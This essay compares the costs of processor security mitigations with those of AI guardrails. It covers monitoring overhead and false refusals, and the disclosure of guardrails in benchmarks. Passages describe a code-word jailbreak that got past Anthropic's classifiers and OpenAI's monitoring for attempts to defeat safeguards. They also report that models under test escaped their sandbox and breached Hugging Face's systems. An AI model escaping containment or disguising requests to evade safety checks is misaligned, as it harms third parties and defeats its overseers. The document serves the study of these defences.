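Artificial Analysis forbids providers from recognising its traffic and serving it differently, and it compares results from its main account with results from ordinary test accounts. A provider therefore can't openly switch off its guardrails just for the test. In this respect the rule is stricter than SPEC's, which lets a sponsor choose any configuration the vendor supports.

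But a provider that runs no guardrails for anyone complies fully. On request, providers must confirm the model version, the length of text it accepts and its numerical precision, but the list does not mention safeguards. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse, so Artificial Analysis has a separate accuracy test that can reveal the difference. The lack of a guardrail would not lower accuracy on ordinary questions, and it might raise the score because the model would answer questions that a guardrail would have blocked.

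False refusals are also hard to see in the reliability figures. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* leaves safety blocks out of a provider's error rate. This avoids penalising providers for having guardrails, but it also makes a provider with badly tuned guardrails look as reliable as one with good guardrails.

### Scores with the safeguards on and off

Guardrails had an unusually visible effect on test scores when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. If a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this fallback on about 8% of its index tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reported it in under 5% of sessions in ordinary use. Customers pay for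 the rerouted requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, so the filters also raised the measured cost.

The score could depend heavily on how the tester handled flagged questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from another tester, Vals AI, which scored Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If the two models were about equally accurate on these questions, the filters must have flagged roughly 40% of them. Fable 5's score on Vals's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because few of the index's tasks touched the filtered subjects.

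Both GPQA figures reflect performance a customer could get. Developers who connected to the model directly received a refusal unless they enabled the fallback. Anthropic's own coding tool switched models automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

A test can also leave the safeguards out altogether. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

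AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the test measures what an attacker could do after getting past them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in the public product. A customer who tried the same attack through OpenAI's public service might get a refusal, and the 12 successes don't show how often that would happen.

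Processor tests can likewise measure either what the hardware can do with its safeguards off or the performance its owner will get with them on. Readers can easily confuse the two when a short account gives the score without saying whether the safeguards were on. Constantin's headline leaves this out, although the article's summary mentions that they were off.

### What an AI disclosure line would have to state

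AI evaluators follow parts of SPEC's rule, but they have no shared requirement. AISI prominently stated the condition of its test. Artificial Analysis now includes the fallback in a model's name, so its entry for the newest Anthropic model reads "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)". These are sensible choices by individual testers, but Artificial Analysis's terms don't require other providers to say which guardrails were running.

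SPEC's "Yes", "No" and "NA" would not be enough for AI. A processor either has a particular repair or lacks it, but an operator can make a guardrail stricter or looser at any time without changing its name. A useful disclosure would need more detail, some of which Artificial Analysis already gave for Fable 5:

| What the disclosure should state | Why it matters | June 2026 report on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
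| Which subjects the guardrails cover, and whether they check prompts, answers or both | A check on prompts alone can miss harm in the answer | Subjects only |
| The version or date of the guardrails | The operator can retune them after the test | Not given |
| Whether customers get the same guardrails by default | The tested product may differ from the one on sale | Public version, tested before launch |
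| What happens to a flagged request, and how it counts in the score | This can move a model from 2nd to 94th | Opus 4.8 answers, and its answers count |
| How often the guardrails intervened | A reader can judge how much of the score belongs to another model | About 8% of tasks |
| How much delay and cost they added | A buyer can compare protected services fairly | Fallback cost included in one test's total, delay not given |

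Any figure for how often the fallback is used needs a stated unit. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the fallback produced about 4% of output tokens. The 8% reported in June was a share of tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The same filters could have produced both if flagged tasks had shorter answers than the rest.

A version number and a list of subjects would reveal little that an attacker couldn't learn by trying a few prompts, and operators worried about helping attackers could keep the exact thresholds secret. Checking the answers is harder, since only the operator can see which guardrails are running. A tester could still send a fixed set of borderline prompts from ordinary accounts and watch whether the refusal rate changed.

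These questions would fit well in a shared standard. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft proposal for measuring AI services, covers the gateways through which customers reach a model, and operators can place guardrails in those gateways. Artificial Analysis could also act alone, because it decides which providers to list and can already remove those that break its terms.

Disclosure would probably influence AI buyers less than server buyers. A company that sees "No" beside Meltdown has reason to worry about its own data, whereas the harm that AI guardrails prevent would often fall on someone other than the buyer. A developer who sees "no guardrails" beside a fast, cheap model may therefore expect fewer refusals to be the only effect on them.

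## Design choices that kept processor protections switched on

Linux developers withdrew STIBP as a general default within weeks, but other protections against the same family of attacks have stayed on for years. Usually engineers had found a way to keep most of the protection with less slowdown. They replaced a slow mechanism with a faster one, built the fix into new chips, moved the boundary an attacker has to cross, or limited a protection to the programs and machines that seemed to need it.

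### Retpoline

Spectre variant 2 exploits indirect jumps, where the program looks up the destination as it runs and the processor tries to guess it in advance. Software can't turn off this guessing, so Paul Turner, an engineer at Google, found a way to plant a harmless guess that the processor would use instead of the attacker's.

His method relies on function returns. When a program calls a function, the processor writes the address to come back to onto the stack, a region of ordinary memory. It also keeps a private copy in a small return predictor, so that it can guess the address without waiting for memory. The two copies normally match. The method that Turner, in *Retpoline*, describes makes them differ. To jump to an address D, the program does this:

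1. It calls a nearby piece of code. Both copies of the return address now point to a tiny endless loop.
2. That code overwrites the copy on the stack with D. The processor's private copy still points to the loop.
3. The code executes a return. The processor guesses from its private copy and runs ahead into the loop, where it can do no harm.
4. The processor reads the stack, finds D, discards the work it did in the loop and continues at D.

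The program loses the benefit of prediction for that jump. In Turner's tests, the sequence took as long as an ordinary indirect jump with prediction disabled, to within a few cycles. If a jump usually goes to the same place, programmers can recover much of the lost time by having the program first compare D with the expected address. If they match, the program uses a direct jump, whose destination is fixed in the code. Otherwise, it uses the retpoline. If the comparison takes 2 cycles, the retpoline takes 30, and nine jumps in ten go to the expected place, the average is 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 5 cycles.

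Google could apply retpoline by recompiling its software, without changing source code. Treynor Sloss reports almost no lost speed, particularly in tests that combined retpoline with branch prediction hints, so a company that only recompiled might have lost more. Google also published its compiler changes and licensed the technique to everyone for free.

Linux developers had to choose between retpoline and Intel's IBRS in the first days of January 2018. David Woodhouse (2018) wrote in *Re: Avoid speculative indirect calls in kernel* that IBRS on existing chips was "Horribly slow". The next day Arjan van de Ven of Intel proposed making retpoline the default, with IBRS as "an opt-in for the paranoid". Woodhouse was willing to accept this, but noted that kernel developers rarely accept an optimisation that opens even a small theoretical security hole. He wrote that retpoline was sufficient on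 Intel chips older than the Skylake generation of 2015, but that on Skylake "it's complicated".

A week later he submitted the patch that turned retpoline on by default for all processors (Woodhouse 2018, *x86/retpoline*). Torvalds objected furiously to further patches that would have written to the IBRS register on every entry to the kernel. He argued that the kernel already had retpoline there, "with less overhead" (quoted in Linux Journal's *diff -u*).

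On Skylake, the complication was the return predictor's limited size. If a program returns from more nested calls than the predictor can hold, it runs out of entries, and some chips then use the predictor that an attacker can train. Turner had described this weakness and supplied code that refills the return predictor with 16 harmless entries at risky moments, such as a switch from a virtual machine to the hypervisor. He expected most programs would not need protection against running out of entries in normal use. Brinkmann (2022) recalls in *Patches for new Retbleed AMD and Intel microprocessor vulnerability may have significant overhead* that developers set aside worries about returns in 2018 because an attack seemed impractical.

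In *RETBLEED*, Wikner and Razavi (2022) of ETH Zurich demonstrated a practical attack on returns. They showed that returns can behave like indirect jumps under certain conditions, and that an ordinary program can choose the destination the processor predicts for them. Their analysis tool found many exploitable returns in the Linux kernel. On fully patched machines, they read kernel memory at 219 bytes a second on Intel's Coffee Lake, a descendant of Skylake, and 3.9 kilobytes a second on AMD's Zen 2.

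The affected Intel chips had to go back to IBRS. On the affected AMD chips, the kernel replaced its returns with direct jumps to a single protected return. SecurityWeek puts the overhead of these fixes at up to 28%, and ITPro's *Retbleed hardware-level flaw brings overhead woe to Intel and AMD* puts it at 14% to 39%. ITPro also reports Intel's statement that Windows already had the mitigations on by default. Linux users had four years of better speed from the faster mitigation, but those with vulnerable chips lost that gain all at once when the fixes were applied.

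Developers responded by looking for another substitute that would have little effect on speed. Phoronix's *Retbleed* describes work by Intel engineers on call depth tracking, in which the kernel counts its nested calls so that it can refill the return predictor before it runs out. AMD's repair for Inception, the 2023 attack on return prediction, also used Turner's idea. According to Linux kernel documentation's *Speculative Return Stack Overflow (SRSO)*, the repair makes the processor mispredict every return in the kernel, sending it to a controlled location much as retpoline does. The Interrupt Injection attack of August 2026 bypassed that repair too.

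### Repairs in silicon

By February 2018 Intel was promising an enhanced IBRS for its next chips. Woodhouse (2018), in *x86/speculation*, described the expected design, in which the processor labels each prediction with the privilege level at which it was learned and whether the processor was running a virtual machine at the time. When running the kernel, the processor then never uses a prediction planted by an ordinary program. The kernel can therefore switch the mode on once and leave it on, and the processor can still predict the kernel's indirect jumps.

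Torvalds disliked that the plan required software to enable enhanced IBRS, whereas chips with the Meltdown repair would simply report that they were safe. To him, this implied that Intel never meant to properly fix the flaw that enhanced IBRS addressed. The distinction made little difference to most owners because Linux enables the mode automatically at startup.

A hardware repair also lets the kernel drop software repairs, such as KPTI on a chip that resists Meltdown. A log in the benchmark results *Linux 6.2 Retbleed* lists one Intel machine as "Not affected" by Meltdown, L1TF and MDS, and as using enhanced IBRS to protect against Retbleed. Starting that machine with mitigations=off saves no time on the first three, because the kernel wasn't spending any on them.

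On recent chips there may be little other speed to recover, since the overheads Behrens measured were small. In some of his tests, computing-heavy programs ran slightly faster with the mitigations on. Differences that small are mostly noise, so an owner who turns off the mitigations on such a machine may gain no speed.

People with older machines get none of this until they replace them. One reader of Corbet's article on STIBP remarked cynically that a company that can't make its new processors faster may only need to make the old ones slower. There is no evidence that Intel planned this, though the repairs gave owners of old chips a reason to upgrade.

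Researchers have also repeatedly broken the hardware repairs, as the attacks of 2025 showed, and a machine's owner can't see when a repair has failed. IBPB, the barrier that clears the predictor between programs, is supposed to remove all old predictions. In *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, Wikner (2024) found that faulty microcode on two recent Intel core designs left some return predictions in place, and he used them to attack one program from another. The barrier had been slowing machines with those cores while protecting them only partially.

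### Site Isolation

Browsers had a harder problem because they constantly run untrusted code. Chrome displays pages in renderer processes, which have restricted access to the rest of the machine. Before 2018, one renderer could hold pages from several websites, for example when a news page contained an advertisement from another site. A Spectre attack in the advertisement could read everything in the process, including passwords for the other sites.

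Browser makers first tried to make the attack harder. They made clocks less precise, rounding the time to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond. They also removed SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets parts of a web program share memory and can serve as a precise clock. These changes broke legitimate programs, including a web version of the design software AutoCAD. Attackers could also build other clocks or magnify the timing difference until a coarse clock could detect it.

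The developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, added defences to the machine code that V8 generates. One masks array indexes, much as Firefox's engine does. The slowdown was negligible on a test of ordinary web use but could reach 15% in heavy computation, according to V8's *Untrusted code mitigations*. The developers concluded that they could not block every variant in software, and at least once a later compiler optimisation accidentally undid a mitigation.

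Chrome's Site Isolation is designed for attackers that can read everything in their own process, so it keeps other sites' data out of that process. Each renderer process holds pages from only one site, and a page embedded from another site runs in a different process. A malicious page could still request another site's private data as if it were an image, so Chrome also blocks such responses before they reach the renderer. Site Isolation relies on the processor and the operating system to prevent attacks across processes.

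Google turned this on for 99% of Chrome's desktop users in version 67, in mid-2018, and kept the last 1% back to monitor performance. Reis (2018), in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome*, gave the price as 10% to 13% more memory and expected most users to see no change. The fuller account in Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), *Site Isolation*, compares equal groups of Windows users with and without it over two weeks:

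| Measure | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 | About 40% more |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12% more |
| Time until a page first shows content, faster loads (25th percentile) | 457 ms | 467 ms | 2% longer |
| The same after pressing "back" or "forward" (25th percentile) | 177 ms | 227 ms | 28% longer |

Chrome's memory use rose much less than its number of processes because each process was smaller. Memory use looked far worse in a laboratory test of single pages, where one gaming site that needed ten processes used 89% more. The increase is smaller in normal use because most people have several tabs open, and embedded pages from the same site can share a process. Chrome hides the delay of starting a process by starting it while the page is still downloading and by keeping a spare one ready. This works less well for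 the back button, because the page often loads from the browser's cache and there is no network delay during which to start the process.

Once sites were separated, Chrome removed the V8 defences on desktop and restored SharedArrayBuffer and precise clocks. Users gave up some memory but regained the speed they had lost to the weaker V8 defences. *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, by awhalley, creis and colleagues at Google, had already described the code-level defences as a stopgap that Google might eventually roll back because they slowed the browser.

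Unlike most security repairs, Site Isolation was under way years before Spectre became public. Google was building it to contain attackers who exploit ordinary bugs in the renderer. The project took five years and changed or added some 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's pages, a type of bug that Site Isolation blocks by design. A team starting in January 2018, with only Spectre to justify the work, might well have decided against it.

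### Protection for some programs and some boundaries

The replacement policy reduced the slowdown from STIBP by applying it to fewer programs. Administrators could also choose intermediate settings, such as having the kernel use the IBPB barrier for every program but reserve the slower STIBP for programs that requested it. One commenter on Corbet's article explained that the kernel has to be told whether two threads trust each other because it largely can't determine this itself.

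In 2025 Linux developers added a way to describe the machine instead of the programs. Before then, an administrator who wanted something between full protection and none had to know the individual flaws and their options. Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* instead lists five boundaries that an attack might cross:

| Boundary | Default | When an administrator might switch it off |
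|---|---|---|
| Program to kernel | On | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| Program to program | On | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| Virtual machine to host | On if the kernel can host virtual machines | No untrusted virtual machines |
| Virtual machine to virtual machine | On if the kernel can host virtual machines | No untrusted virtual machines, or only one in total |
| Thread to thread on one core | Partly on, with SMT left running | Core scheduling already keeps untrusted work apart |

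The kernel selects the mitigations needed for the boundaries that the administrator leaves protected. On a server that rents out virtual machines but runs only trusted programs of its own, the administrator can boot with `mitigations=auto,no_user_kernel,no_user_user`. This turns off KPTI, because Meltdown matters only between a program and the kernel. The mitigations for MDS and Retbleed stay on, because a malicious virtual machine could also exploit those flaws.

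Developers place new flaws under the same five headings, so an administrator who switches off protection for one boundary gives up future repairs only for that boundary, whereas mitigations=off gives up all of them. David Kaplan of AMD, who wrote the documentation, was also thinking of future defences when he separated attacks on the kernel from attacks between programs. Kernel developers control what code runs inside the kernel, so they may be able to lower that risk with new defences, but Kaplan (2025) observed in *Document new attack vector controls* that the same usually isn't true of other people's programs.

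The boundaries are not fully independent. The kernel keeps a map of all physical memory, so a program that can read the kernel can read other programs through it. Complete protection between programs therefore requires protecting the kernel too. This is in the documentation, but its first example of the new syntax switches off protection only between programs and the kernel. The machine then keeps running protections between programs that an attacker may be able to bypass by reading the kernel.

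### What the lasting designs have in common

| Design | Remaining cost | Someone who does nothing is | What it replaced | Record as a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | No prediction for the kernel's indirect jumps | Protected | IBRS on older chips | On since January 2018, replaced on some chips after Retbleed |
| Enhanced IBRS | A few cycles per kernel entry on average | Protected, with a new enough chip | Retpoline and STIBP | Still on, with later additions |
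| Meltdown-resistant chips | Close to none | Protected, with a new enough chip | KPTI | Permanent |
| Site Isolation | 9–13% more memory | Protected on desktop | V8's code-level defences | On since 2018 |
| STIBP per program | None for most programs | Unprotected, unless the program asks | STIBP for everyone | Narrowed again in 2021 |
| Attack-vector controls | None of their own | Protected, except partly between threads | Choosing flaw by flaw | Everything on since 2025 |

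Low overhead clearly helped, but it can't fully explain why these protections stayed on. KPTI remained on by default for older Intel chips despite large slowdowns in kernel-heavy tests. Site Isolation's memory overhead is around the 10% at which Szekeres and colleagues expected protections to fail to be adopted, although their figure concerned running time. Users are less likely to notice extra memory use than a slower page, at least on a machine with memory to spare.

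Google also knew Site Isolation's overhead before it affected most users. Its engineers first switched the feature on for small groups, compared them with everyone else, and fixed the slowest parts. By contrast, it was an outside tester who found the slowdown from STIBP. A protection with a large but expected overhead may be less likely to be removed than one with an unexpected overhead.

Designs that protect people automatically don't require them to make a decision. Desktop Chrome users never had to decide whether protection against Spectre was worth the extra memory, and most Linux users don't know whether their kernel uses retpoline or enhanced IBRS. Linux has switches for its protections, but users have to look for them. That keeps people from turning off a protection on a whim, but it also means they can't consent to the speed or memory they lose.

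Removing redundant layers reduced the overhead of several of these protections enough to keep them on, but it is the riskiest feature they share. Once Chrome had dropped the V8 defences, it had less protection against a gap in Site Isolation. Researchers found such a gap in 2021 with an attack called Spook.js. Chrome treats all pages under one registered domain as a single site, so a hostile page on one subdomain could end up in the same process as a login page on another. The Hacker News (2021) reports that Chrome responded by separating browser extensions from one another and extending isolation to sites where people log in through another company. The attack still required considerable expertise, and the V8 defences might not have stopped it.

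### Who gets left out

When developers narrow a protection, they have to guess who needs it, and they usually leave out someone who does. Site Isolation used too much memory for many Android phones. Chromium's *Site Isolation* records that Chrome 77 brought the feature to only some Android devices, more than a year after the desktop launch. Owners of cheap phones were unlikely to know they lacked it, or to be able to get it without buying a better phone. Chromium kept the V8 defences on platforms without Site Isolation, so these users still had some protection, though it was weaker.

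Other companies that build V8 into their products can be less protected. V8 turns off its code-level defences by default on platforms where it assumes the product will isolate processes. A company that runs strangers' scripts in one process on such a platform, and never reads the guidance, has neither the code-level defences nor process isolation. Some companies share a process knowingly. Cloudflare, for example, can put tens of thousands of customers in one process at a time.

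Website owners have a similar burden. A site that hosts its users' code should put that code on a separate domain to close the gap that Spook.js exposed. Röttger and Janc (2021), security engineers at Google, describe further protections that web developers have to enable themselves. The visitors whose data is at stake can't enable these protections and usually can't tell whether the site has.

Chrome's developers found a partial solution by tying protection to a feature web authors want. Awhalley and colleagues describe a plan to offer SharedArrayBuffer only to pages that opt in to stricter isolation. Web authors who don't opt in will notice the missing feature, which gives them a reason to read the instructions. By contrast, the developer of an ordinary Linux program that never requests STIBP won't notice anything missing.

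The harm from narrowing a protection depends largely on who has to act. The attack-vector controls leave protections on unless an administrator who wants more speed looks up the setting and changes it. Under the STIBP rules, a program that needs the protection must request it, and since 2021 this has applied to sandboxed programs too. People notice when a machine is slow and look for a setting to fix it, but nothing prompts them to look for a missing protection against a silent attack.

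## What AI guardrails add to compute and delay

The overhead of a processor mitigation depends mainly on how often a program crosses a security boundary, while that of an AI guardrail depends on how much text the check reads, how much it generates before reaching a verdict, and the size of the model that runs it. Users notice this overhead only if the answer has to wait for the check.

### Where each check spends computing power

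The computation a language model does is roughly proportional to its size, counted in parameters (the numbers it learned in training), times the number of tokens it handles. For a separate guard model, this gives a rule of thumb:

compute overhead ≈ (guard's size × tokens it handles) ÷ (main model's size × tokens it handles)

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes an answer of 500. A guard with 8 billion parameters that reads only the prompt adds about 5% to the compute. A guard of the same size that checks the answer as it streams, with the prompt as context, processes all 1,500 tokens and adds 8%. Running both adds about 13%.

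Some guards generate reasoning before they give a verdict. If a guard generates 300 tokens of reasoning about the whole exchange, the rule gives an overhead of 9.6%. The real figure is probably higher, because chips generate tokens less efficiently than they process a prompt.

The fourth kind of check monitors an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and produces 1,000 tokens in each. A monitor that reads each step once processes 100,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole record after every step, it processes about 5 million, 50 times as many. Operators can avoid most of this extra processing by storing the monitor's calculations for text it has already read, or by rereading the full record only when something looks wrong.

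| Check | What it handles | What the user waits for if it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the prompt | The prompt | One reading of the prompt, before the first word |
| Classifier on the streamed answer | The answer, often with the prompt | A short check on each piece of text |
| Guard that reasons first | The same text, plus its own reasoning | All of the guard's reasoning |
| Monitor on an agent | Reasoning, tool use and results over many steps | A check before each action |

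### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic described its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. These separate models checked prompts and answers and were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. Under those rules, its model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

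Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute costs by 23.7%, so an operator that needed 100 chips to run the model would need about 24 more for the classifiers. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. (Anthropic writes "0.38%", but it also describes a later rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which fits only if the earlier figure was in percentage points.)

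Attackers still found ways through. Some told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that read the answer together with the prompt. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half but increased compute by another 50%. The overhead rose to about 36% of the model's own compute if the 50% is relative to the earlier classifiers, and higher if it is relative to the model. Anthropic later reduced the overhead to about 1% by first screening everything with a probe that uses little compute.

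### Guards that reason before they judge

A simple classifier reads a text and gives a verdict straight away, which works badly when the same words could be innocent or dangerous. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built a guard that argues both sides. Take the question "Which cleaning products should never be mixed?" The guard would handle it like this:

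1. It writes the strongest innocent reading, for example that the user wants to avoid an accident at home.
2. It writes the strongest harmful reading, for example that the user wants to make a poisonous gas.
3. It compares the two and picks the one that the prompt supports better.
4. It gives its verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the words in the prompt that led to it.

The guard has to write all four steps, although only the last contains the verdict. Islam and colleagues limit the length of each piece of reasoning to save time, and note that earlier reasoning guards did not consistently outperform simpler ones. Any gain in accuracy therefore has to be large enough to justify the delay.

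*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) measured that delay on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. It reports accuracy as F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of texts it flags that are harmful.

| Guard model | Reasoning | Tokens per check | Time per check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
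| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | None | 3.7 | 0.11 s | 75.6 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | Written out | 289 | 4.41 s | 83.8 |
| GuardReasoner, 3 billion | Written out | 282 | 3.80 s | 83.2 |
| CoLaGuard, 8 billion | Internal | 13 | 0.34 s | 83.8 |

Written reasoning made a check take 40 times as long and raised the score by about 8 points. The time depended much more on the length of the reasoning than on the size of the guard model. The smaller GuardReasoner has less than half the parameters of the larger one but was only 14% faster, because it generated almost as much text.

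Sai and colleagues developed CoLaGuard, a guardrail that learns from written reasoning but then reasons in six steps within its internal activations. It matched the accuracy of the larger GuardReasoner and was 13 times faster. However, nobody can read its reasoning, so any bias it picked up in training may be harder to find.

### When the delay reaches the user

A user notices a 4.41-second check only if the answer waits for it. Suppose the main model needs half a second to produce its first token, and a guard on separate hardware checks the prompt. Using the times above, the added delay before the first word would be:

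| Arrangement | Guard takes 0.11 s | Guard takes 4.41 s |
|---|---|---|
| The model starts after the guard has cleared the prompt | 0.11 s | 4.41 s |
| Both start together, and the answer waits for the guard | None | 3.91 s |
| Both start together, and the answer does not wait | None | None |

The first two arrangements are blocking and the third is asynchronous. For a harmless prompt, all three need the same amount of computation. The asynchronous check adds no delay because the user gets the response without waiting for its result, but the user may have been reading for almost four seconds by the time a slow guard flags a problem.

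The second row also shows why users may not notice a blocking check. If the main model reasons for a minute before it answers, even the slow guard finishes first. An asynchronous check can still add some delay if it runs on the same chips as the main model, because requests would queue for longer on busy days.

OpenAI uses both kinds. Its internal tool Safety Reasoner reasons about whether content breaks a written policy it is given. For images and for the video generator Sora 2, it checks the output step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time. In other cases it runs asynchronously to keep the delay low, and OpenAI can still step in if it detects something unsafe. For subjects such as biology, small classifiers first pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should review.

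OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the share of total compute devoted to safety reasoning was "as high as 16%" in some recent launches. This maximum probably describes a product's early days better than its normal running, because OpenAI often starts a new model with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks. If the total includes the safety reasoning, a 16% share adds 19% to the compute used for other work (16 units for every 84).

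### False refusals

A program slowed by a Spectre mitigation still produces the right result, but a user whose harmless request is wrongly blocked by a guardrail gets no answer, and adding more chips doesn't help. The closest processor counterpart is probably the browser makers' removal of SharedArrayBuffer, which broke some legitimate web programs. Developers could find out which programs had stopped working, though, whereas a user can't easily predict which questions a guardrail will refuse.

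Even a low rate of false refusals produces many of them, because most requests are harmless. With an increase of 0.38 percentage points, Anthropic's first classifiers would have added about 3,800 false refusals per million harmless requests. If people also made 100 requests for help with a weapon, and the classifiers stopped them all, there would be 38 false refusals for each dangerous request stopped. That may be justified if the weapon could kill thousands of people, but it would not be if the guardrail only blocked rude jokes.

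False refusals also mostly affect people who work in the guarded subjects. For example, Claude Fable 5's filters triggered far more often on graduate-level science questions than in ordinary sessions. A biologist may find a service almost unusable even when the operator's average looks excellent. Some of these users will rephrase the question and try again, and the operator pays for the extra attempts.

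Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested guard models on requests based on AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings. They started with a request that broke a rule, then changed as little as possible to make its purpose legitimate. A guard that reacts only to alarming words will treat both versions alike. A selection of their results on the simplest requests:

| Guard model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
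|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 27% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 46% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 34% | 3% |

The larger Llama Guard, the fastest guard in the timing tests, rarely flagged harmless requests but missed two-thirds of the harmful ones. The smaller one did no better than chance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of Safety Reasoner, caught nearly all the harmful requests but also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues built BabelGuard themselves and trained it on other examples from the same collection as the test requests, which gave it an advantage.

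These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, where few harmless requests resemble harmful ones so closely. They also depend on how the requests are worded. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote the requests in official or professional language, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged almost none of the harmless ones but caught only 72% of the harmful ones.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

The best-known recent figure for the overhead of AI monitoring is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate of about 20%. It mostly covers models that OpenAI was training and testing, rather than use by customers.

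Two events led to it. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for offensive hacking skills escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, the company found it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes that level as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

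OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response to the breach. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored these workloads one at a time, under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published.

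OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. The new rules covered:

- all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
- from 7 August, all other use of Astra with tools as well.

The monitoring starts with probes that check the model's activations at every token. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes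 that it is a false alarm.

This check is asynchronous, so the agent keeps working in the meantime. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second could produce 180,000 tokens in that hour. The sandbox therefore has to contain any damage until someone reacts. False alarms are also more disruptive here than in a chat, because an alarm that staff can't explain in time stops a whole run.

OpenAI estimates the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and adds that it varies substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model without changing its parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model first attempts many tasks, which is inference, and the training software then adjusts its parameters according to the results. If the attempts use 70% of a run's compute, monitoring them adds 14% to the run's total. The effect on OpenAI's total compute depends on how much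 of it the company monitors, which The Next Web notes OpenAI did not disclose. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of its compute, the overhead would be 2% of the total.

The 20% also excludes OpenAI's work to rebuild the environments in which its models run, which the company says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays may have mattered more to the company than the chips that run the monitors.

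An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and that the company will not pass it on to customers. This is a small concession, because customers never bought most of the monitored work. But OpenAI has to pay for the monitoring out of its own budget, which leaves less money for research and new products.

OpenAI's own text applies the rules only to Astra inference with tools, though The Next Web reports that they cover all Astra inference. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) also discusses customers' use of Astra separately from the internal system. The 20% therefore shouldn't be read as overhead on an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

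Put on the same basis, the three published figures are surprisingly close:

| Published figure | What it is a share of | Extra compute per 100 units of other work | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: 23.7% | The model's own compute | 24 | Checks on prompts and answers |
| OpenAI, 2025: up to 16% | Total compute | 19 | Safety reasoning in some launches |
| OpenAI, 2026: roughly 20% | Monitored inference compute | 20 | Training and tests with tools, and Astra's tool use |

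The similarity may be a coincidence, since the three systems do different jobs and one of the figures is a maximum. It could also reflect how much compute companies are willing to use on checks before they look for a design that needs less.

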